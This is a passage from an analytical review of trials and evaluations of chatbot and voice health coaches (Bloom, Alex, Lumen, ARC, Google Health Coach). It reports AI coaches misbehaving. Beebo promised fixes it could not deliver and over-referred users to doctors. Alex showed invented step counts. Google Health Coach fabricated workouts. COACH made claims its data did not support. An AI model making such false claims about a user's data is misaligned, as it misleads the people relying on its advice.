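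Both groups were more active during the study than in the three months before it, but there was no untreated group, so this doesn't show that either app worked. The study took place in May and June, so better weather may have helped. The payments and the knowledge that researchers were watching may also have helped.

The evidence for changes in attitude is also tentative. The researchers asked many survey questions and ran no significance tests on the answers, to avoid spurious findings. The groups differed most clearly in how they judged the exercise they were already doing. They barely differed in confidence or perceived barriers, which might be expected to matter more for doing extra exercise.

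The interviews help to explain this pattern. People in both groups mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications for keeping them on track. Beebo was most useful when a plan fell through. One participant, kept in by rain, decided with Beebo's help to walk around a shop instead, and another with foot problems could adapt activities that an ordinary programme would not have changed. Several came to count gardening or housework as exercise, or felt less guilty about a missed day. These are real benefits, but they do not necessarily make people more active.

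Some participants wanted a tougher coach. One complained that Beebo "kind of was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan. Others found it repetitive, and many began giving one-word answers as the weeks went on. Beebo also made mistakes with the app's controls and sometimes promised to fix a problem later, which it could not do. These problems may be why usability scores fell further in the Bloom group.

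Another complaint was that Beebo sent people to the doctor whenever they felt unwell. Bloom checks every reply for five kinds of harm and rewrites any it flags: physical injury, disordered eating or poor body image, mental health risks, motivation through guilt, and inaccurate advice. On 100 test examples written by outside researchers, the filter caught 96% of the harmful replies, but about a fifth of those it flagged had been labelled "safe" (the team later judged seven of the labels wrong). After the rewriting step, the filter flagged fewer than 2% of the harmful replies again. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same filter checked the rewrites.

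### Empathy that users hardly noticed

Li and colleagues tested whether a more empathetic coach would get people to walk more, using three WhatsApp coaches based on GPT-4o. They instructed one version not to express empathy and let another respond in the model's usual manner. The third identified messages that called for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and chose its response based on how health professionals had answered similar messages. Participants had a session every 48 hours for six weeks and switched to a different version each week, so each person served as their own comparison.

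Of the 33 people who started the study, 16 left before they had tried all three versions, and the researchers excluded four more from the analysis for incomplete surveys or a faulty setup. The remaining 13 were mostly young women, and they reported their own step counts.

Participants averaged 4,741 steps a day with the unempathetic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one. Neither these differences nor those in how much steps changed within each week were statistically significant. Reported steps rose over the six weeks, but everyone had a coach throughout, so the study can't show that the coaching caused the increase.

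The evidence for empathy comes from other measures. Intention to follow the coach's advice rose faster with the empathetic coach than with the unempathetic one, as did confidence in being able to follow it. The difference was 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or less than a tenth of a point a week. Average intention was highest with the unempathetic coach. The abstract associates empathy with a larger increase in steps, but with 13 people and no significant difference, there is little reason to believe this.

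Among those who dropped out, half (about nine people) had last talked to the unempathetic coach and a sixth (about three) to the most empathetic one. With so few people, the difference is less impressive than the fractions suggest.

Many participants didn't notice that the coach's manner had changed. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the unempathetic version clearly lower for empathy but found no significant difference between the ordinary and clinical empathy versions, so the comparison between those two was weak. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy can motivate people without their noticing it. This is possible, but the step counts don't support it.

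Participants cared more about being held to account and being remembered than about the coach's empathy. One felt "pressured to do something because it will ask me again". Another told the coach that an ankle injury had healed, but it kept treating the injury as a barrier. Several found the sessions short and repetitive, partly because the researchers had kept the content uniform so that only empathy would vary.

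### An AI exercise partner

The largest and longest of these studies tested a companion rather than a coach. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 280 people from a student volunteer pool in Lausanne to exercise alone, with a human stranger, with an AI partner called Alex that looked human, or with a version of Alex that looked like a cyborg. Everyone had a goal of 10,000 steps a day, and partners could see each other's progress and exchange messages.

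Alex ran on GPT-4o and sent a message if the user had been silent for a day. To make Alex appear to walk too, the model invented a step count for it every hour, based on the user's recent steps and intended to offer a suitable challenge. Participants knew from the start that Alex was an AI. The partnerships began in late October 2024 and lasted three months. The researchers then switched off the social features and tracked steps for another three months.

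Phones recorded the steps, but only 128 of the 280 participants supplied data for the full six months. In the statistical model, steps in the group exercising alone fell by 0.11 units between the baseline and the partnership phase, and steps in both AI groups fell by 0.10 units more than that. The published table doesn't explain its units, which look like standard deviations. At the follow-up, the change in steps was 0.12 units lower than the solo group's in the cyborg group and 0.20 units lower in the group with the human-looking Alex.

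The researchers had predicted that steps would increase more with a partner than without one, and they summarised this prediction as "partially supported". For the AI partners, the significant results were in the opposite direction, and the trial does not support the idea that an AI partner increases walking. It also does not establish that Alex put people off walking, because direct comparisons of step levels between the AI groups and the solo group were not significant in any phase, and the analysis left out more than half of those randomised.

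The study also provides little evidence in favor of human partners. During the partnership phase, people with a human partner walked significantly more than those with the cyborg, by 0.28 units. However, the estimated gap between the same two groups was already 0.22 before anyone had a partner, so the partnership can't explain most of it.

The one measure on which Alex did better than human partners was bond, which participants rated at around 4 to 4.5 out of 7 for Alex and about 2.6 for humans. The ratings came from part of the Working Alliance Inventory, which Bickmore and Picard had also used with Laura. Human partners scored about a point higher for social presence, the feeling of being with someone. Silacci and colleagues call this a "partnership paradox", but the explanation may be fairly ordinary. Alex always answered, while the human partners were strangers, some pairs never exchanged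 a message, and one participant who tried to talk got curt replies and felt rejected.

Alex was less convincing as a rival. Some participants used its step count as a target and went for a walk when they fell behind. Others could not take it seriously, and one said "there isn't a person walking in front of me". Alex could also be tactless, for example by urging people to walk when they had good reasons not to.

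### Too small a study, or too small an effect

These results may mean that the studies were too small or too short to detect a real benefit, or that conversation does little to change how much people exercise.

Size is clearly a problem. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the effect size, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.3, which is typical of health apps, requires about 174 people per group. Bloom had about 27, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.76 reliably. (Repeated daily measurements help somewhat, so this is a conservative estimate.) Since the control app already offered plans, reminders and a garden, the extra benefit of an LLM was never likely to be that large. The Lausanne trial was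 bigger, but even with all 280 participants it had only a 62% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect.

The argument that the benefits need more time to appear is less convincing. Jörke and colleagues point to theories of behaviour change in which attitudes shift before habits, and the weekly trend in steps leaned in Bloom's favour. But daily use of Bloom fell by two thirds in four weeks, so a benefit that takes months to appear would have to come from conversations that many people will have largely given up by then, or from changes in attitude that outlast those conversations. Three months with Alex also produced no sign of a delayed benefit, although Alex is a poor test of what a good coach could do because it pretends to go for walks itself.

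The other explanation fits what participants said. They valued the conversation, but most of them credited their exercise to having a plan and being reminded of it. The explanation also fits the Laura trial, in which participants liked the more sociable coach better but did not exercise more. If this explanation is right, a chatbot adds little to an app that already provides a plan, but it may still help someone who would otherwise have none, which would be compatible with the 735 steps in the older trials.

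The evidence so far slightly favours this second explanation, but only for large benefits. An increase of a few hundred steps a day would have been easy to miss in any of these studies, and could still be worthwhile if the software costs little to run.

Jörke and colleagues call for a study of several months to a year with hundreds of participants. To separate the two explanations, it would need three versions of the same app: one with no LLM, one in which an LLM personalises the plans and notifications but can't chat, and one with the full coach. The second version is needed because Bloom's control group lacked both personalisation and conversation. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 people per group, or more than twice as many if people dropped out at the Lausanne rate. Phones or watches should record everyone's activity for a year, even if they stop opening the app.

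If the chat group did better within the first month, the earlier studies were too small, whereas a difference that appeared only after several months would mean they were too short. In that second case, the researchers could check whether the people whose attitudes had changed most at one month were the ones who stayed active. If there was still no difference between the groups after a year, 400 people in each would give a confidence interval of about ±0.14, narrow enough to rule out an effect of 0.2. Developers would then have to justify the chatbot by how it makes people feel about exercise.

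## Voice-based coaches

The LLM exercise coaches communicated mainly in writing, and none clearly got people to walk more. In a small 2021 trial, though, people who talked to a coach through an Amazon smart speaker increased their walking by about 2,700 steps a day more than a control group. That coach was not an LLM, and neither was Lumen, a later voice coach for depression and anxiety. There is almost no trial evidence on LLM voice coaches.

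### An Alexa walking coach for cancer survivors

In *Randomized trial of two artificial intelligence coaching interventions to increase physical activity*, Hassoon, Baig and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 inactive, overweight cancer survivors to three groups of 14. Most were women who had had breast cancer, and the average age was 62. Everyone wore a Fitbit for a baseline week and the four-week trial.

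One group got MyCoach, which ran on an Amazon Echo speaker at home. Users could ask it about their progress, request health tips or look for local places to exercise. A second group got SmartText, which sent three personalised messages a day but could not receive replies. The control group got a booklet that recommended 10,000 steps a day.

| Average steps a day | Baseline week | Four weeks of trial | Change |
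|---|---|---|---|
| MyCoach (voice) | 5,684 | 9,302 | +3,618 |
| SmartText | 5,522 | 7,141 | +1,619 |
| Booklet | 4,847 | 5,733 | +886 |

The paper reports that MyCoach users gained 3,569 steps a day more than the control group and 2,161 more than the text group. Those figures are too high. They are the gaps between the groups during the trial, and they ignore the gaps that existed beforehand. Compared with the control group, the correct difference in change is

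$$(9302 - 5684) - (5733 - 4847) = 2732$$

A rough recalculation from the published intervals puts this advantage between about 700 and 4,800 steps, so it remains statistically significant. The advantage over text messages shrinks to 1,999 steps and is no longer significant.

An extra 2,700 steps is nearly half an hour of walking and almost four times the average gain with older chatbots. But the trial's small size is a reason to doubt the result. With 14 people in each group, a difference of less than about 2,000 steps would not have been statistically significant, so any positive result had to be very large, whether the effect was real or due to chance.

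The trial also can't show that speech was responsible. MyCoach answered questions whenever people wanted, about twice a day on average, while SmartText sent messages on a schedule and users couldn't reply. The two programs also used different algorithms, and a researcher visited each MyCoach user at home to set up the speaker. A written coach that replied on demand might have done as well. Bloom, a coach of that kind, showed no clear benefit, but it was compared with a full exercise app rather than a booklet.

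### Lumen

Lumen, also built on Alexa, delivers problem-solving treatment. In this short therapy, the client picks a problem, sets a goal, thinks of possible solutions, chooses one, carries it out and reviews the result. The therapy suits a voice assistant because short, specific questions can guide the client through these steps. Lumen has eight sessions of about 12 minutes over 12 weeks.

*Effects of a virtual voice-based coach delivering problem-solving treatment on emotional distress* (Kannampallil, Ajilore and colleagues, 2023) reports the pilot, in which researchers randomly assigned 42 adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety to Lumen and 21 to a waitlist. Thirty-four of the 42 Lumen participants completed all eight sessions. That is a high rate, but a human health coach introduced them to Lumen in person, scheduled their sessions and phoned those who fell behind.

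The paper gives medium effect sizes of 0.49 for depression and 0.51 for anxiety. These come from the raw changes in scores, and the Lumen group had slightly worse symptoms at the start, which left it more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduced the advantage on the 21-point depression scale from 1.95 points to 1.33. Dividing by the spread of the changes gives

$$d \approx \frac{1.33}{3.98} \approx 0.33$$

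The same calculation for anxiety gives 0.34. Both adjusted differences have confidence intervals that include zero, so the pilot's results are consistent with either a useful effect or no effect. The only comparison was with a waitlist.

The improvement within the Lumen group is also easy to overestimate. The group averaged 12.7 on a separate 27-point depression questionnaire at enrolment, 10.3 by the first session and 6.9 by the last (Lv, Kannampallil and colleagues, 2023, *Association Between User Interaction and Treatment Response of a Voice-Based Coach*). About 40% of the fall came before Lumen had delivered any therapy. The researchers had selected people with high scores, which tend to fall without treatment.

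Kannampallil and colleagues also scanned participants' brains during a task that required self-control. Activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control, fell in the Lumen group relative to the waitlist. The difference just met the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect, but again the confidence interval included zero. Within the Lumen group, people whose activity rose tended to report more improvement in problem solving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fall is beneficial.

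The larger trial nevertheless uses this brain measure as its main outcome. *Study of a PST-trained voice-enabled artificial intelligence counselor for adults* (Ronneberg, Lv and colleagues, 2024) assigns 100 people to Lumen, 50 to a human coach who delivers the same therapy, and 50 to a waitlist. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry record, *Study of a PST-Trained Voice-Enabled Artificial Intelligence Counselor(SPEAC) for Adults*, lists the trial as completed with 200 participants.

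The human-coached group is a major improvement on the pilot, but the trial is still rather small for measuring effects on symptoms. Comparing 100 people with 50 gives only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, roughly the adjusted effect in the pilot. A comparison of Lumen with human coaching would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.34, so even if their average results were identical, Lumen could still be modestly worse.

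### Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in 2018

Many people ask voice assistants about their health without being in a coaching programme. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) tested what could happen when people act on the answers. Participants read a short scenario about medication or an emergency, questioned an assistant in their own words and said what they would do next. One scenario described a person with a headache, asthma and a nut allergy who was taking a blood thinner. A doctor and a pharmacist then rated the worst harm each action could cause.

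In 226 of 394 tasks (57%), participants gave up or ran out of time without deciding on an action. Of the 168 actions they reported, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, and 27 of those could have been fatal.

| | Alexa | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| No action reported | 125 (92%) | 29 (22%) | 72 (56%) |
| Potentially harmful actions | 2 | 27 | 20 |
| Harmful share of reported actions | 18% | 27% | 35% |

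Siri led to the most harmful actions, mainly because it gave participants something to act on more often. When participants did reach a decision, the rate of potential harm was higher with Google Assistant than with Siri. Alexa was fairly safe only because it gave participants almost no useful help.

One participant asked Siri how many drinks were safe with the opioid OxyContin. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then. The researchers analysed 44 harmful cases in detail and attributed 20 to the user alone, often because the user had left out an important fact.

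These figures do not estimate harm in everyday life, because the researchers chose tasks they knew were beyond the assistants and the harm ratings assumed the worst case. The figures are also a poor guide to current systems, since an LLM can take account of several facts in one question. But an LLM will also answer many questions that Alexa would have failed to understand, so safety depends more on whether the answers are right.

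Tests of newer systems mostly leave out the human user. For example, *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) converts 500 medical questions, some of which begin with an expression of fear, into synthetic speech and compares the models' spoken and written performance. This can detect whether a model becomes less safe when it switches from text to speech, but it misses the errors that people make when they leave something out or misunderstand the reply. Those errors led to many of the harmful actions in 2018.

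### An LLM voice coach for older adults

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of an LLM voice coach. The coach, ARC, runs on GPT-4o Realtime, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 used it at home for three days. In some sessions, ARC asked about their mood or memory. In others, it taught memory techniques, invited them to reminisce, or helped them plan social and physical activities.

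Participants found ARC fairly useful (3.6 to 3.9 out of 5) and said they would probably use it. They rated its ease of use lower, at 3.2 to 3.4, even though 89% had used an LLM chatbot before. The analysis left out 18 of the 98 people who enrolled, mostly because they had not finished the study, so opinions in the full group may have been less favourable.

The more useful part of the study examined whether ARC followed its coaching instructions. Another language model checked the transcripts for the required techniques. ARC used more than 90% of them in the mood and memory check-ins, but only 59% in the social sessions and 54% in the physical health sessions. Viranda and colleagues note that a conversation can run smoothly even if the coach never draws out the person's motivation or makes an action plan. Both are central to health coaching, and users had no checklist to help them notice such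 omissions.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the final human check of the labels covered only 12 conversations, but the difference between asking about symptoms and coaching is large enough to take seriously. Speech may not be the cause of this difference, since the study had no written version of ARC for comparison, and newer models may follow the instructions better. Viranda and colleagues suggest that software should keep track of which steps remain, much as GPTCoach does with a separate prompt.

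The study had no control group and did not measure health outcomes, so it can't show whether ARC helped anyone. Earlier research on voice-based agents is limited. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, a review of research published up to 2023, found 31 studies, only two of which used a voice-based agent. Newer trials are under way. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, for instance, is the protocol for a randomised trial in elite athletes who get anxious before competitions. The researchers registered the trial in June 2026 and were still recruiting when they published the protocol.

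### What speech changes

Speech recognition adds a source of error that typed coaching lacks. Lv and colleagues counted how often Lumen could not interpret what a user said. The average fell from 6.5 times in the second session to 2.3 in the seventh, although these counts included internet faults and wrong commands from users. People with more of these breakdowns did not improve less or feel a weaker bond with Lumen. They could at least tell that something had gone wrong and try again.

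Errors can be more dangerous when the user adapts to them. In one scenario from the 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues, an elderly man clutched his chest and collapsed. Siri misheard the participant's question, so the participant asked a simpler one about a man falling down and got advice about falls rather than about a possible heart attack. The study excluded non-native English speakers because the assistants had misunderstood them so often in a pilot.

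The pace of the conversation also matters. ARC waits for three seconds of silence before it replies, because older people often speak more slowly and pause for longer. In *Design and Formative Evaluation of a Virtual Voice-Based Coach for Problem-solving Treatment*, an early user test of Lumen, participants said the pace made them feel pressured.

Spoken advice is also harder to check because there is nothing to reread. One participant in the 2018 experiment received a correct answer from Google Assistant that was too long to take in by ear, and acted on only part of it. Participants trusted Siri most, partly because its screen showed a transcript of what they had said and the source of the information. Siri also led to the most harmful actions, so a screen is not a sufficient safeguard. A screen is still useful for coaching because people need to look back at their plan during the week.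 Lumen's users had a printed workbook as well as an iPad.

Other people at home may overhear a voice coach. A speaker in the kitchen will ask about low mood in front of whoever is there, whereas a phone screen can keep the question private. There is little direct research on how much this bothers people. The ARC study measured comfort with a related issue, the sharing of personal data, on a seven-point scale. Participants were slightly less comfortable with information going to relatives or other carers (5.05) than with ARC using it (5.50). They were also less comfortable about voice recordings than about basic personal details. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of tests for speech models, includes cases in which the words are harmless but the audio reveals that other people are listening. A model that detected this could hold back a sensitive question.

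Speech should help people who find it hard to read, type or use a small screen, but the coaching studies have mostly recruited other people. ARC's users were experienced with mobile devices. In the Lumen pilot, the benefit for depression appeared larger among people with lower digital health literacy (skill in finding and using health information online), but only 11 of the 63 participants scored below "high" and none scored "low". *Comparison of Smart Display Versus Laptop Platforms for an eHealth Intervention* describes a better test, a trial that enrolled 387 older adults with at least five chronic conditions. It offers the same programme on a voice-activated display or a laptop to see whether people use the display more and whether their health improves as a result.

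Evidence is mixed on whether a voice makes a coach seem more human. In 2018, the typical participant rated all three assistants as "definitely a computer", and early users of Lumen felt that it lacked emotional engagement. Yet in the later pilot, Lumen's users rated their working relationship with it at 5.0 to 5.3 out of 7. Those who gave higher ratings improved more, though feeling better may also have led them to rate it higher.

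ARC's users generally agreed that it had tailored the conversation to their health, abilities and preferences. Viranda and colleagues compared its replies with the information it held about each person and found them barely more similar to that person's own profile than to other people's (effect size 0.08). The measure could have missed subtler adjustments, such as a change of pace. Even so, people can evidently feel that a coach knows them even when it makes little use of what they have told it. To find out whether the voice adds to that impression, researchers would need to give one group the same coach in writing.

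## Google Health Coach and its evaluation framework

Google Health Coach is an LLM coach for exercise, sleep, diet and general wellbeing that Google made widely available in May 2026. It can draw on much more personal information than the voice coach ARC. Google has described in detail how it tests the coach but has published few results. Users have caught it inventing workouts, and no published trial shows that it improves health.

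### What the coach reads and how it answers

The coach began as an optional preview in the Fitbit app in October 2025. Google started the general release on 19 May 2026, renamed the app Google Health and set the price at $9.99 a month. Users must be adults with a Fitbit or Pixel Watch. In its help pages, Google tells them not to rely on the coach for any medical purpose, which also affects how regulators treat the coach.

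The coach uses data on steps, heart rate and sleep from a watch or wristband. Users can photograph meals, upload training plans and record menstrual cycles, and the coach also considers location and weather. Americans can add their medical records. According to *Google Health*, the app's listing on the US government's Medicare site, these include lab results, medications and allergies.

Patel and Thng (2025), in *How we are building the personal health coach*, describe a coach that divides its work among several AI agents. A conversation agent works out what the user wants, calls on the other agents and writes the reply. A data science agent fetches and analyses the user's figures, writing code if necessary. Domain expert agents, such as one for fitness, draw up and adjust plans.

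Their example is the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" To answer it, the coach has to:

1. check that it has enough recent data
2. choose suitable measures of sleep and exercise
3. compare nights after exercise with other nights
4. set the result against the user's usual range and figures for the wider population
5. take account of earlier conversations and write an answer.

A fluent reply can contain a mistake from any step. Even a correct comparison would not prove that exercise improved the user's sleep, because lower stress could lead people both to exercise and to sleep better.

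### Who can see the data

The coach saves details from conversations, such as past injuries, as "Coach Notes". Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, a help page from the preview period, warns that deleting a conversation does not delete the notes made from it, which users have to delete separately.

On the same page, Google promises not to train generative models on these conversations without separate consent. Human reviewers may read a conversation if the user sends feedback about it or agrees to research use. Feedback can also give reviewers access to related health data. Google says it does not use health and wellness data for Google Ads and keeps the two kinds of data separate.

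These promises matter because HIPAA, the main US medical-privacy law, does not cover most consumer health apps. Axios' *The perils of connecting wearables with medical records* (2026) explains that a record loses HIPAA protection when a patient moves it from the doctor's office into such an app. The doctor's copy remains protected. Protection for the app's copy depends on company policy, varying state laws and the Federal Trade Commission, which mainly pursues unfair or deceptive practices.

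If Google broke its promise about advertising, the commission could treat that as deception. But the promise doesn't rule out every other use of the data, and HIPAA sets no minimum standard for this data. A Senate bill to extend privacy protections to health apps and smartwatches had made little progress by June 2026.

### How SHARP works

SHARP stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe how Google used it on two forerunners of the coach, Insights explorer and Ask Coach. The framework divides the work into preparation, evaluation and review. In more detail, it works like this:

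1. Developers write test questions. They used 385 for Insights explorer and 415 for Ask Coach, such as "Should I start going to bed earlier?" Another 19,490 were designed to provoke hateful, sexual, dangerous or otherwise unacceptable replies. (Testing how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis requires more than this.)
2. Raters receive written guidelines, practise on examples and get feedback.
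3. Eighteen generalists rate helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Fifteen doctors and scientists, some of them Google employees, rate safety and check medical claims. Many questions have yes-or-no answers, but helpfulness has five grades and overall harm has four, from "innocuous" to "severely harmful".
4. Automated raters extend the testing. Simple programs measure length and readability, while an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores qualities such as harm, factual accuracy and tone. Developers then fix problems, starting with the most serious, and test again.

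Most of the paper's numerical results are about the raters. It measures their agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Guidelines raised median agreement from 0.05 to 0.75. In a separate comparison, agreement was 0.22 among raters who had only guidelines and 0.80 among those who also had interactive training. The exact figures deserve little weight because the results for guidelines alone differed so much between the two tests. High agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

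The paper gives no SHARP scores for either chatbot, so outsiders can't tell how often the replies failed or whether later versions improved. It also doesn't report how closely the automated raters matched the human ones.

Google also released Insights explorer to volunteers, and about 13,300 people used it between October 2024 and February 2025. They liked seeing trends in their data, but complained that the chatbot ignored some kinds of data, told them obvious things and did not remember earlier conversations. Google then gave Ask Coach a memory. Winslow and colleagues reasonably present this as a success for staged release, since the earlier tests had not revealed these complaints.

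### One reply, scored twice

Suppose a user asks whether to go for a run today. The coach replies that the user slept five hours, two less than usual, and ran six miles yesterday, so they should take a 20-minute walk instead and go to bed by 10:30. The sleep figures are correct, but the user did not run yesterday.

Here is how a rater might score this invented reply on some of the SHARP questions, first from the text alone and then with the user's activity log:

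| Dimension | Question | Text alone | With the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | How harmful is it overall? | Innocuous | Innocuous |
| Helpfulness | How helpful is it? | Very | Slightly |
| Accuracy | Does it contain factual errors? | No | Yes |
| Relevance | Does it address the whole question? | Fully | Fully |
| Personalisation | Does it use stored data correctly? | Apparently | No |

The safety score stays the same because an unnecessary rest day is unlikely to hurt anyone. The same kind of error could be more serious if the coach overlooked a hard workout and told an injured user to train again. The accuracy rating depends entirely on whether the rater can check the run.

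### Invented workouts

In 9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker with an imperfect AI*, Will Sattelberg describes two weeks with Google Health Coach, which based his daily advice on a six-mile run he had never taken. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) had reported the problem five days before the general release, though it gave the distance as five miles. It also quoted a description of the coach's advice as "pretty shallow".

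Sattelberg also found that the coach lost track of a weightlifting session it had already commented on and miscounted his weekly workouts. A 15-minute kickboxing session that never happened appeared in his account, though he couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the rest of the app had added it. However, the coach kept track of his overall goals and tried to fit his exercise plan around his poor sleep.

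Similar complaints continued into August, when TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* collected reports of invented runs and of laundry-folding recorded as swimming. The coach also kept asking one user about a cruise that had not yet happened. Google had not answered TechRadar's questions when the article appeared.

These reports can't show how common the errors are, because people with complaints are more likely to post. Some reviewers were impressed, and SlashGear's *FitBit Air Review* called the coach one of the smartest uses of AI its writer had seen.

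Patel and Thng report Google's figures of more than a million human annotations and over 100,000 hours of human evaluation, but they don't say how many replies contained errors or how often reviewers compared a reply with a real user's records.

Pre-release review works well for general advice. If a coach recommends a dangerous amount of exercise, an expert can spot the problem without knowing the user. To spot an invented run, the expert needs the user's data, because "You ran six miles yesterday" is true for some people and false for others. Test data can include a user's history, but it may not include the combination of missing readings, corrected entries and old notes that causes an error after release. Memory helps the coach personalise its advice, but it also gives the coach more information to misuse, as the cruise example shows.

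Rare errors can also look negligible in a test. Suppose one message in 200 mentions a false workout, a rate chosen only for illustration. A set of 415 test replies would contain about two. But the coach sends messages in the morning, in the evening and after workouts. For someone who gets three a day, the chance of seeing at least one false workout within two weeks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{42} \approx 0.19$$

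or almost one in five. After release, Google depends partly on users to report such errors, since its privacy rules limit which conversations reviewers can read. For something as simple as a workout, software could check each claim against the log before the coach sends it.

### Users, experts and developers disagree

People differ on what makes good coaching, even when there are no factual errors. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to talk to five versions of a Gemini coach. Google lists the paper among the research behind its product. About two thirds of participants preferred one of the two versions that balanced questions with recommendations. The lowest-ranked version had instructions based on expert coaching and used motivational language, but it asked too many questions and gave too little useful advice.

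Three professional coaches and an LLM judge then rated the same 155 conversations. The table shows how closely their ratings agreed with the users', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and the researchers call anything above 0.4 fair:

| | Experts and users | LLM judge and users |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Working relationship | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Motivational interviewing | 0.25 | 0.26 |
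| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The judge did best on goal setting, but none of the goal-setting questions predicted how satisfied users were. A developer who relied on the judge could therefore improve the scores without making the coach more satisfying to use.

Users were also less satisfied when the coach explored their reasons for wanting to change, although this is central to motivational interviewing. This may be because the least popular version of the coach did it most. The Laura trial showed that satisfaction is not enough to judge a coach by.

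In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) presented QUORUM, a framework in which users judge whether advice is relevant, experts judge whether it is sound, and developers judge whether it matches its sources. They tried it on COACH, a GPT-4o system that answers questions from cancer patients and survivors about their own health diaries.

The 19 users rated how well the advice fitted their situation at 3.9 out of 5, and six cancer information specialists rated its correctness at 4.0. Two developers took a closer look at ten replies and found that only 79% of the 66 claims about users' diaries were consistent with the data. With 6.6 claims in an average reply, and assuming that errors occur independently, the share of replies with at least one unsupported claim would be

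$$1 - 0.79^{6.6} \approx 0.79$$

The users' ratings barely reflected this. Privacy rules kept the specialists from seeing the diaries, so they could not have found the errors. Users could have checked, but many of the errors were exaggerated patterns, which are much harder to notice than a reported run that never happened. For example, a user who is told that they sleep badly after busy days may believe it.

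The developers also found that 22% of the general advice went beyond the cancer information website COACH was supposed to use. Half of this was harmless elaboration, such as naming nuts and yoghurt as protein-rich foods, and the developers found no dangerous advice.

Users and specialists differed most on tone, which users rated at 4.3 and specialists at 3.7. About a quarter of the specialists' comments criticised the tone or language, for example as condescending or unsympathetic. Many also said the Dutch was too difficult. Users didn't share that concern, but the specialists may have had a wider range of patients in mind. One user pointed out a problem that only a patient could have known about: COACH recommended seeking support from friends and family, but this user found social contact exhausting.

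### Predicted adherence is not adherence

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) described software, developed at Google Research, that forecasts what a change in habits might achieve so that an LLM coach can use the forecast. It simulates 12 weeks with more steps, sleep or cardio exercise, then ranks the options by expected benefit and by how far they depart from the person's usual behaviour. An LLM turns the highest-ranked options into a plan.

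The benefit is a fall in "Coachable Health Age", calculated as

$$\text{health age} = \text{actual age} + \frac{1}{0.1}\sum_i w_i \ln(HR_i)$$

Each $HR_i$ is a hazard ratio, the relative risk that earlier studies associate with a habit or measurement such as daily steps or resting heart rate. The weights $w_i$ avoid counting overlapping risks twice. For example, raising daily steps from 5,000 to 8,000 lowers health age by

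$$\frac{0.4773 \times 3 \times \ln(1/0.88)}{0.1} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

The formula produces this reduction whenever the person's average step count rises, whether or not their health has improved. The measure is somewhat associated with later illness, but it only slightly improved predictions based on age, sex and body mass index.

Five lifestyle coaches compared plans made with and without the simulations for 49 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the simulation-informed plan for overall quality in 175 of 245 comparisons (71.4%) and thought people would be more likely to stick to it in 174 (71.0%). All five tended to favor the simulation-informed plans. Clinicians judged the exercise intensity safe in 99.2% of ratings of the simulation-informed plans and 97.6% of ratings of the others.

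The coaches' preference is clear, but it may partly reflect more persuasive writing. The versions differed most in whether a plan contrasted the benefits of changing with the consequences of not changing (73.5% against 5.7%), and only one version had forecasts to use for this. Clinicians thought some of the forecasts, of a health age four or five years lower after 12 weeks, were too optimistic. An exaggerated forecast could make a plan seem more motivating but disappoint the person who follows it.

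The 71% adherence figure is a prediction about people who never received the plans. Lifestyle coaches know a lot about why people give up, but they could not see these people's work schedules or caring duties, as some pointed out. Such predictions can also be wrong, as the Johns Hopkins researchers found when older people turned out to be their app's heaviest users.

Lee and colleagues say randomised trials are still needed. Researchers could give some people simulation-informed plans and others ordinary plans, then compare their activity over the 12 weeks and beyond. To test whether Google Health Coach itself improves health, a trial would also need a group with the same watch and app but no coach, and would have to measure outcomes such as blood pressure or HbA1c as well as health age.

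## Diet advice that did harm: bromide poisoning and the Tessa chatbot

Google can check its coach's statements against a record of the user's workouts, but a general-purpose chatbot often knows very little about the person asking. A mistake about food can also do more damage than an invented run. In one case, a man developed psychosis after he consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. Doctors documented his illness but never saw the advice. In another case, Tessa, a chatbot that researchers had built to prevent eating disorders, gave users tips on losing weight. People published Tessa's advice, but the reports identified nobody who fell ill because of it.

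### Three months on sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

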